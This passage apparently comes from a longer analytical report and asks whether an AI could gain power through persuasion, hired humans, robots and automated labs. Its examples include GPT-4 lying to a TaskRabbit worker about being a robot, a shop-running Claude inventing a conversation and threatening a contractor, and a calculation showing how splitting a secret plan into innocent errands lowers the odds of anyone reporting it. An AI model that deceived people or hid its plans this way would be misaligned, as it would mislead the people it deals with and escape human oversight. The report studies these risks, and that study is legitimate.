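
All the expert debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Among participants who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the human group.

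Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The coaching reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

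The slower AI also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI's lead therefore seems to have come mostly from how much it could say in the time available. Its skill still mattered, because even the slower version matched people who had trained for years.

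The fourth experiment measured how much people gave to charity after a conversation with either a canvasser or an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. The AI was therefore about three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of about 15 pence is more certain.

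The experiments took place in a setting that suited the AI. Canvassers usually talk to people in person, where a friendly face may help, but here they had to type. The participants had agreed to take part in paid research, so nobody could walk past or shut the door. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also much easier than breaking the law or risking a job for a stranger, and the results are little evidence of how many people would do either.

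Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same proposals a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1, about four and a half months after their conversation, those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than the rest. The fading might not matter if an AI needed only one action on one day, but to keep supporters for longer it would have to keep talking to them. The experiments did not test whether repeated conversations build up a larger effect.

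The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a case of repeated contact. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users demanded it back. The companion points out that the model had only flattered its users and had not tried to recruit supporters. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days but withdrew it again in February 2026 despite further protests, so the users' attachment delayed the decision without giving the model any control over it.

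### Paying strangers for errands

The first well-known case of an AI engaging a human worker came from a test of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, ran the test. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one, and told the worker that it had poor eyesight. The worker then solved the puzzle.

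The researchers gave GPT-4 a good deal of help, though the story spread as proof that an AI could hire people by itself. GPT-4 could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions and passed on its messages. The researchers also suggested TaskRabbit and supplied the account. But GPT-4 came up with the lie itself, and the lie convinced a worker who had asked if they were dealing with a robot.

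In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened as a marketplace where AI agents could hire people. An agent can search profiles, post a job, choose an applicant and release the payment, all through software. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some of the first offers: $100 to hold up a sign in a crowded place, $5 for photos of things an AI might find fascinating, and a trip to a post office to collect a package. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* notes that this figure doesn't show how many people have earned anything.

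It is hard to tell how many of the employers are machines. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found that 99 of the 303 jobs it counted on RentAHuman on 20 February had come in through channels meant for software. But people can use those channels too, and the site had labelled all 99 posters as human. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May, nearly all from RentAHuman. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and those came from 20 displayed names. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the site's founder told El País that people who run or use agents post most of the jobs.

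The number of completed jobs is equally uncertain. In February, Mehta and Deshkumar found 37 jobs with the status "completed", but 35 of them showed no worker in any of the available positions. By the end of May, employers had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare studied. Only about half of those listings asked for any action in the physical world.

Reporters have confirmed a few errands. In October 2026 a human artist who wanted to try the site paid someone $70 to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". In Porto someone earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, without learning why. In March a man released a lobster into the sea and filmed it on the seabed for a bot called Klawfman, which had offered $270. Futurism's *Liberation Day* reports that he complained he hadn't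 been paid, that the bot's human handlers said they had sent the money, and that the job was not strictly automated.

Other workers had less luck. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* summarises a test by Reece Rogers of WIRED, who offered to work for $5 an hour and heard from no agent until he applied for jobs. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* reports that four registered workers told El País no AI had ever hired them, and that one of them had accepted tasks that nobody paid for.

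Some companies that sell AI assistants have a more reliable arrangement, in which a paid person takes over a task when the software can't do it. Vesti.bg's *Зад вашия AI агент все пак може да стои човек*, a summary of a CNBC report, names Dazzle, Duckbill and Wajo as examples. At Wajo these tasks include phone calls and CAPTCHAs, so a version of the 2023 test is now an ordinary service. But the company recruits and pays the workers, who answer to it rather than to the software.

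### Shops with an AI manager

An errand takes an hour or two, but running a shop requires an AI to deal with suppliers, staff and customers for weeks. In spring 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, in an experiment called Project Vend. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, provided people who filled the shelves for an hourly fee.

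The shop started with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Its biggest loss came from metal cubes, which a customer had requested as a joke and the model sold for less than it had paid. The model gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also described a conversation about restocking with an Andon employee it had invented. When a real employee corrected it, the model threatened to find another contractor. The next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and a tie.

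Later in 2025 Anthropic repeated the trial with newer models, better software and more shops, and the shops mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. The model still nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958. It also offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

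Reporters at the Wall Street Journal were harder on the machine that Andon Labs installed in their newsroom late that year. They persuaded the model to make everything free, and it gave away a games console. Andon added a second AI as a manager to enforce discipline, so a reporter forged board documents stripping the manager of its powers, and the AI accepted them. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

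In 2026 Andon Labs moved to businesses open to the public. It gave an agent called Luna a shop in San Francisco, where Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose staff. In Stockholm an agent called Mona managed a café. The Associated Press reported in May that the café had taken about $5,700 in its first weeks but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000, much of which had gone on one-off costs. Mona ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a small café, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, but the baristas still came to work and sold coffee.

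These trials show that people will take instructions from a program when someone they trust takes responsibility for it. Andon Labs signed the leases, and the shop workers in San Francisco are legally its employees, with guaranteed wages whatever Luna decides. The model chose whom to hire, but its authority came from the company, which could withdraw it at any time.

### Checks, refusals and loyalty

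Individuals in the cases above were bad at checking whom they were dealing with, which weakens the objection that such checks would keep a machine from getting human helpers. The TaskRabbit worker asked and believed the answer, and the man in Porto apparently did not need to know who wanted the video. On RentAHuman, the checks are mostly on the workers, who were asked to prove who they were in 31 per cent of the listings that YeckehZaare studied. Institutions do better, since a bank that asks for a passport will stop a program that has none, unless a person lends it one or it uses a convincing forgery.

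People can also refuse, as Rogers did with the flowers, or as a software maintainer did when an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests submitted malicious code. A single refusal may not matter to an agent that can ask thousands of others. But people also talk. Rogers wrote about the pushy agent for a national magazine, and the lobster's rescuer complained in public. If a secret plan needed 100 people, and each had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reported it would be 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the agent divided the work into innocent-looking errands, and this cut each person's chance of reporting it to 0.1 per cent, the plan would stay secret about 90 per cent of the time. None of the trials tested this, because none involved a secret plan.

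The objection that contracts need a legal person has held up in every trial. RentAHuman's terms make the client behind an agent responsible for what it does and for paying the workers. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) also notes that the agent usually works for a company or a developer who connected it to the site. The need for a legal person protects against a program that acts entirely alone. It protects much less when the owner does not watch what the program signs, and not at all when the owner wants the harm.

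The trials gave the most support to Elkus's objection, in The New Atlantis, that people would cheat a machine that depended on them. He had cited Uber and Lyft drivers who worked together to trigger higher fares from the software that managed them. Anthropic's staff and the Wall Street Journal's reporters treated the shop models in much the same way. Newer models and stricter procedures reduced the losses, so part of this weakness was probably a lack of skill. The models are also trained to be helpful to whoever is talking to them, which is a disadvantage when running a shop, and a model trained differently might bargain harder.

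Loyalty remains untested, because nobody in these trials had to give up more than a few hours or some pennies for the AI, and the errand workers had no reason to help again if the money did not arrive. Human leaders keep their followers partly by promising them things such as a post or protection from enemies, and followers have to believe that the leader will still be there to deliver them. An AI that its developer can replace next month is in a weak position to make such promises. Some of GPT-4o's users defended it without pay or promises, but only by writing messages to OpenAI.

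## How much does AI lack without robots, laboratories and factories?

An AI that acts through people depends on them to keep working for it. To do without them, it would need machines that could repair equipment, run experiments and build more machines. People still do most of this work, and this fact is the basis of the strongest argument that physical means are the main limit on an AI's power.

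### Repair crews and factories

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this argument in 2023 in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He wrote that few if any robots had the dexterity to fix overhead power lines or underground fibre-optic cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. An AI needs servers and power lines to run, so if it killed the people who maintain them, it would destroy its own means of support.

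An AI without robots would need people to replace its computer hardware as it broke. In a 2024 paper on its Llama 3 model, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 processors, or nearly eight a day, and traced most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions with little help from staff, so an AI could probably keep running for some time after the last technician left. But restarting a program does not repair a broken processor, and the number of working ones would fall until someone fitted replacements. The most advanced processors come from a handful of chip plants, which depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

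Lee's argument gives an AI a reason to keep people alive until robots can replace them. It doesn't show that people would stay in charge until then, since governments depend on electricians and still rule them. It also assumes that the AI would foresee the consequences and care about its own survival.

Lee told a reader that even an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers couldn't simply start making killer robots. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were building, and some would report it. Building the factory on a remote island would first require a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries.

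This is a good argument against a secret army, but a weaker one against an AI that takes control of machines people have built openly for their own purposes. Lee accepts that we would be in trouble if we put AI in charge of everything and it turned against us. Another reader pointed out that a computer already directs staff in Amazon's warehouses to take items from shelves and pack them, so a hostile program in that computer could send goods anywhere.

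In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Lee adds that the Manhattan Project's physicists could do little with their ideas until the US government mobilised vast resources to enrich uranium. The project's accounts support him. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $1.9 billion, of which about 4 per cent went to the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, and more than 80 per cent to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. These shares don't measure importance, since the plants would have been pointless without the physics, but they do show that thinking was a small part of the work.

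### What more intelligence can't speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei tries to work out where more intelligence would stop helping. He expects a great deal from AI. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies have no bodies, but they can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei thinks even they would run into five limits.

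Physical processes limit how much faster thinking can speed up a project. Cells take a certain time to grow, however intelligent the experimenter is, and many projects need experiments in sequence because each one builds on the last. A project that needs 30 such experiments, each with one week of planning and three weeks of cell growth, will take 120 weeks. Planning a hundred times as fast would cut this to just over 90 weeks, and no further increase in planning speed could bring it below 90. However, a better planner might need fewer than 30 experiments, which could save much more time.

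Sometimes the data needed to answer a question do not exist. Amodei's example is particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better with the same data, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

Some systems are too complex to predict far ahead. When three stars orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows until the forecast is useless. If the error starts at δ and grows exponentially at rate λ, it reaches the largest tolerable error Δ after a time

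t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

Because the length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, large improvements in accuracy extend it only a little. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by about 20 days, and a million times more accurate by about 40. Better reasoning can't substitute for the instruments needed to make those measurements.

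Human rules and habits would also slow an AI down. The law requires new drugs to go through clinical trials, which often last years, and a law-abiding AI would have to wait for the results. This limit would matter less for an AI willing to break the law, which is the kind that people worried about AI risk have in mind. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss a similar limit on the development of AI itself. Developers of self-driving cars have to test them on real roads to find out how they fail, and people may not want to be test subjects while the bugs are being fixed.

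The last limit is physical law. A square centimetre of chip, for instance, can hold only so many transistors before they become unreliable.

Amodei expects all of these except physical law to loosen with time. An AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces a slow animal experiment, or help improve the system of clinical trials. He thinks that much of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, and that many more talented researchers could raise this rate tenfold or more. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists now use to edit genes. They had known about it since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used this way, which suggests to him that the delay came from a lack of insight.

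The history of CRISPR doesn't entirely support this. In 2005 researchers noticed that parts of the bacterial DNA matched viral DNA, which was the clue to its function. They could see the match only because other laboratories had by then sequenced and published enough viral DNA for comparison. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have lacked much of that data. The 25-year delay was therefore partly in thinking and partly in collecting data.

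### Could an AI design its own factories?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could avoid most of these obstacles by designing a new kind of manufacturing. Lee quotes their description of trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood". Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any mind that understood biochemistry deeply enough could build self-replicating factories for its own purposes. They think the hard part is understanding the language of DNA, and their "best wild guess" is that this would take a superintelligence less than a week.

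If they are right, the present shortage of robots hardly matters. The AI would need help only with the first such factory, which could make the rest. Trees prove that such machinery is physically possible and can run on sunlight, air, water and soil. But trees evolved through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error, so they are no evidence that anyone could design an equivalent by thought alone.

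Lee's objection uses the book's own reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow AI models instead of crafting them, and so can't predict what a model will do. They compare this with evolution, whose specific results "you can't predict" however clever you are. Lee thinks living things are complex in the same way, and that a designer would therefore have to test predictions with real experiments, which are slow and often go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would understand far more than human engineers do, but this is hard to reconcile with their claim that cleverness doesn't help.

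In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and colleagues described a bacterium they had designed with only 473 genes, fewer than any other known organism that can grow on its own in a laboratory. Their first designs, based on existing knowledge, did not produce a living cell. They had to find out by experiment which genes it needed, and they still did not know what 149 of the 473 did. A superintelligence might have inferred some of this from published results, but it would have been working without measurements that no one had yet made.

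The best evidence on the other side is AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind. In 2020 it predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods that can take months or years for a single protein. Many biologists had expected experiments to remain necessary for much longer. But AlphaFold could replace new experiments because it had learned from about 170,000 structures that researchers had determined experimentally over half a century. There is no comparable record for organisms of a kind that has never existed.

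Yudkowsky has long argued that a superintelligence would get much more out of each observation than humans do. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), he writes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But those frames would fit Newton's theory just as well. Physicists needed precise measurements, such as those of Mercury's orbit, to decide between the two. A better reasoner might think of the right hypothesis much sooner and choose the experiment that settles it, but someone would still have to carry out the experiment.

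A commenter at Understanding AI uses rocket design to distinguish thinking from "perspiration", meaning experiments and other dealings with the physical world. SpaceX's third Falcon 1 rocket failed in August 2008 because its first stage still had a little thrust after the engine shut down, and bumped into the second stage. Ground tests had missed the problem because the thrust was too weak to show against air pressure at sea level. SpaceX lengthened the pause before the stages separated, and the next rocket reached orbit eight weeks later. More intelligent engineers might have foreseen the fault and saved a rocket. But to do without tests, they would have had to foresee every other serious fault as well, including those that no test has yet revealed.

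Nobody knows how many experiments a superintelligence would need. Researchers can run a more limited test with current models by giving people the models' knowledge and seeing what physical tasks they can do with it.

### AI advice for novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, a randomised trial run between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the Internet and to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the Internet but no language models.

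Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They were told the goal of each of five tasks, but not the method, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together, the tasks imitated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is not evidence that AI did harm. On one of these tasks, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

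Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added another analysis after seeing the results. It combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by a quarter or more than doubled it. Participants with AI also got further on average, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

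The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would finish. At the rates they actually saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants seem to have lacked both manual skill and correct information. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because video shows how to hold and move things better than text does. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials, so manual skill alone would not have been enough. Participants may also have asked poor questions, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

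The trial used only models from mid-2025. Models from late 2026 make fewer mistakes, and the trial didn't measure how much more they would help. But the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, which a novice outside the trial would have to obtain.

### A robot dog and a drone

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a similar comparison, with a robot in place of human hands. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees, none of them robotics experts, tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. They were randomly split into two teams of four, and only one team could use the model Claude.

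The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team completed six. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim online, gave up on the easiest connection method, had still not connected by lunch and needed a hint from the organisers. The team with Claude told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab it. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball on its own.

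In a second phase, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the computer tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, with no team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The times for Opus 4.7 are averages of three trials.

| Time to complete | People without Claude | People with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that everyone finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
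| Those four and one more | did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |

The robot's body had not changed since 2025. Anthropic's model of that time, working alone, couldn't connect to the robot, so in less than a year a better model had made the same actuator usable. This supports Yudkowsky's view that an intelligent system finds ways to use whatever is available. But the robot was there because someone had bought it, and its manufacturer had already solved the problem of walking. Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the push, while people using a hand controller learned to push the ball back after some practice.

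The first phase involved only two teams for one day, and everyone in it already used Claude at work. The team without Claude was missing a familiar tool, which probably made the gap between the teams larger than it would be among people new to AI.

For Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, Andon Labs tested 15 models on the five parts of a job in which a small drone finds a particular person in an office and follows them. The standard was what Andon's staff had achieved with AI coding tools. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met it at least once in ten simulated attempts on four of the parts, but its average met it on only three. It could not build an accurate map of the office from video. On a real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon's own program did, but it also flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

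In these tests the drone flew slowly through one office with few people in it, so the results are little evidence of how a model would manage outdoors or in a crowd. The mapping error shows that a good actuator is not enough if the system misreads its sensors. Better models may fix this without any change to the drone.

The novices in Hong's trial had to carry out a model's advice by hand, whereas Opus 4.7 sent commands directly to a machine built to accept them. This probably explains part of the difference in results, though the models were also nearly a year apart. How much AI lacks in the physical world therefore depends on how many machines accept such commands and what those machines can do.

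### Robots in 2026

Factories contain most of the world's capable robots. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that compiles the standard statistics, counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, roughly one for every 770 of the world's approximately 3.6 billion workers. Factories installed 542,000 of them that year, more than half in China. Most are arms that stand in one place and repeat movements an engineer has programmed. They can weld a car body faster than any person, but they can't move to the next building and repair a power line.

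Humanoid robots, which have legs and hands, could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. There are no official statistics on them, but the market research firms Omdia and Counterpoint estimate that roughly 13,000 to 16,000 were delivered worldwide in 2025, mostly from Chinese companies. Many went to laboratories, shows and training centres. In early 2026 an executive of UBTech, one of the larger makers, told the Financial Times that its newest model was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker, and only at certain jobs such as stacking boxes. This admission is more credible than most company claims because companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their robots can do.

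General models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements are still unreliable, but they are improving quickly. In a 2025 contest organised by researchers at Stanford University, programs controlled a simulated robot through 50 long household tasks. The winner scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. Dexmal and Hugging Face set up RoboChallenge, which tests models on 30 tabletop tasks using real robot arms. In January 2026 its leading model succeeded in about half its attempts. That failure rate would be unacceptable in a human worker, but a robot that fails safely can try again.

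El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) summarises a study by Anthropic that estimates how much paid work today's robots could do. Physical tasks take up 46 per cent of working hours in the United States, and robots can technically do 74 per cent of that physical work. They can do about half of all physical tasks only in places built around the machine, such as assembly lines, and roughly a quarter in less controlled settings, including public streets. The remaining 26 per cent are beyond any current robot, often because they require fine finger movements or balance.

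The same study estimates that language models alone could affect about 50 per cent of tasks in the economy, and that adding robots raises this to 81 per cent. The difference is largest in transport and logistics, where the share rises from under 15 per cent to about 90. According to NDTV's *Worried About AI Taking Your Job?*, an earlier Anthropic study found that about 30 per cent of workers, including cooks, mechanics and dishwashers, had practically no exposure to AI.

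These estimates come from an AI company, and Dagens PS's *Robotar kan ta över fler arbetsuppgifter* reports that Claude itself helped rate the robots' abilities across some 19,000 tasks. The estimates also treat a job as a list of separate tasks, but a robot that can do several of a nurse's tasks might still be useless on a ward because it can't do the ones in between.

Cost explains why so few robots do the work they are capable of. Robots are competitive with people on cost for only 0.3 per cent of tasks. One is packing goods by hand, which costs about $45,400 a year with a robot and $49,000 with a person. Automating the work of welders, cleaners and dishwashers costs between 3.8 and nearly 6 times as much as hiring someone. If equipment kept getting cheaper by 3 per cent a year, its historical rate, it would take about 44 years for robots that now cost 3.8 times as much as a worker to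 match present wages.

El Español's *Un robot ya puede hacer tu trabajo* (2026) predicts that businesses will adopt robots quickly once they are cheap enough, because engineers have already solved the technical problem. That is too optimistic for tasks that require rebuilding the workplace first. Comparing the price of robots with wages is also a poor guide to what an AI might do if it wanted control instead of profit, since it could accept a robot that cost six times as much as a cleaner. But however much it paid, it would still have to wait for someone to make the robot.

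### Laboratories that take orders from a model

Laboratories are further along than households because much of their equipment already runs on software. In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues built Coscientist, a system that connected GPT-4 to web search, chemical documentation and a robot that measures out liquids. Given a request in ordinary English, it planned two well-known types of chemical reaction, wrote the code for the robot and corrected its own mistakes. It made the decisions by itself, but people carried the plates of chemicals from one machine to the next.

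The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory removed even that step. Its robots worked day and night, mixing and heating powders and examining the products with X-rays, while software chose the recipes and revised the ones that failed. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 intended compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the results and found that at least some of the conclusions were wrong. They argued that the lab had not discovered any new materials, largely because the software had misinterpreted the X-ray measurements.

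A larger trial followed in February 2026, when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and the model used each round's results to plan the next. The companies said this cut the cost of the protein by 40 per cent. Both had a commercial interest in the result, and the problem suited automation because a machine could run many small reactions side by side and measure the outcome easily.

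This arrangement eases one of Amodei's limits without removing it. Each round still took as long as the reactions needed, but in that time the laboratory could test thousands of ideas, while a person with a pipette might have tested dozens. People at Ginkgo still handled the chemicals and improved the procedures. A model connected to such a laboratory can run only the kinds of experiment that the laboratory's builders planned for, and if a machine jams in a way they did not expect, someone has to clear it before the experiment can continue.

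## What has happened when automated systems acted faster than people could?

Many automated systems keep running after something has gone wrong, and some can do a great deal of damage before anyone stops them. The best-documented cases are relevant to the dispute about intelligence and actuators because the systems had direct control over something important but hardly any intelligence.

### Wiener's warning

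Decades before most of these cases, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may act too slowly to control their machines. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before they can react. He argued that machines can outperform people at a task without being more intelligent, because they act faster and more precisely. People may then understand what a machine did only long after it has finished.

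An off switch is not enough to prevent this. Wiener compared the operators to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because they can't feel the position of their legs. Operators may have a working switch and not know, until too late, that they should use it. How long they have to act depends on the process. In another of his examples, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum production and goes bankrupt because the factory runs six months too long before he learns that nobody will buy the bottles.

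The delay has three parts, which are the time people take to notice a problem (t₁), to decide what to do (t₂) and to do it (t₃). If a system causes harm at a steady rate h, the total harm is

H = h (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

A fast system has a large h, so a delay of a few minutes that would hardly matter in a bottle factory can be ruinous.

Wiener was mainly concerned with machines that learn, such as a draughts program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat its programmer. The systems in the later cases did not learn and followed very simple rules.

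| System | Information it used | Rule it followed | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fund's selling program, 2010 | Number of contracts traded in the last minute | Sell 9% of that number | Place orders on an exchange |
| Knight Capital's order router, 2012 | Customers' orders | Keep sending orders, because of a fault | Buy and sell shares |
| Slammer worm, 2003 | None about its targets | Choose Internet addresses at random | Send copies of itself |
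| Patriot air defence, 2003 | Radar tracks and identification signals | Match each track to a type of threat | Launch missiles, with or without a crew's approval |
| Soviet satellite warning, 1983 | Infrared light, as from rocket engines | Report a launch | Sound an alarm |

### The Flash Crash

In the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, 50 years to the day after Wiener's article appeared, US share prices fell to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. The steepest part of the fall took only minutes.

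Staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). They traced the crash to the market in E-mini contracts, which rise and fall with an index of 500 large US companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish.

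The rule usually makes sense because heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that was not true that afternoon. Many of the first buyers were high-speed traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and try not to hold much for long. They were soon selling the contracts to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The CFTC and SEC staff compared this to a game of hot potato. These trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

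By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes, and less than 1 per cent of the morning's buy orders remained. The fall was fastest at the end. Terrence Duffy, who headed the company that runs the exchange, told the US Senate that the price had dropped 12.75 points in about 500 milliseconds on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. The exchange's computers then automatically paused trading for five seconds (Duffy, 2010).

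This pause was a circuit breaker, a rule that halts a system when it passes a set limit, without waiting for a human decision. Many investors leave instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each of these sales can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that if such a chain would have moved the E-mini by more than six points, the exchange stopped matching buyers with sellers. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market then reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day.

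When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise. By 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the drop. The halt worked even though five seconds was too short for anyone to work out what was wrong. It interrupted the chain of automatic sales and gave buyers a chance to place orders before the next trade.

But the halt applied only to the E-mini. Many firms that traded shares had their own automatic limits, which paused their programs so that staff could check whether the prices were real. These pauses protected the individual firms but together removed buyers from the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, which undid some of the damage.

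Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini account's trades on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the high-speed traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, did not change their trading pattern as prices fell and even bought some contracts. But they and the other short-term traders who usually stood between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

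High-speed traders may still have made the market more fragile. On the three earlier days, they made about 34 per cent of the purchases in which a buyer accepted the best price on offer, but 58 per cent of those just before that price rose. So they were often first to take an offer that was about to become a bargain. Slower traders lose money when their offers are taken this way, which gives them a reason to offer less for sale. The study measured patterns, so it can't establish how far prices would have fallen without high-speed traders.

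The fund's responsibility is also disputed. The exchange pointed out that the fund's sales made up less than 9 per cent of the trading while they were under way. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with using a program to place huge sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. He had switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall, and economists disagree about how much he contributed to the fall.

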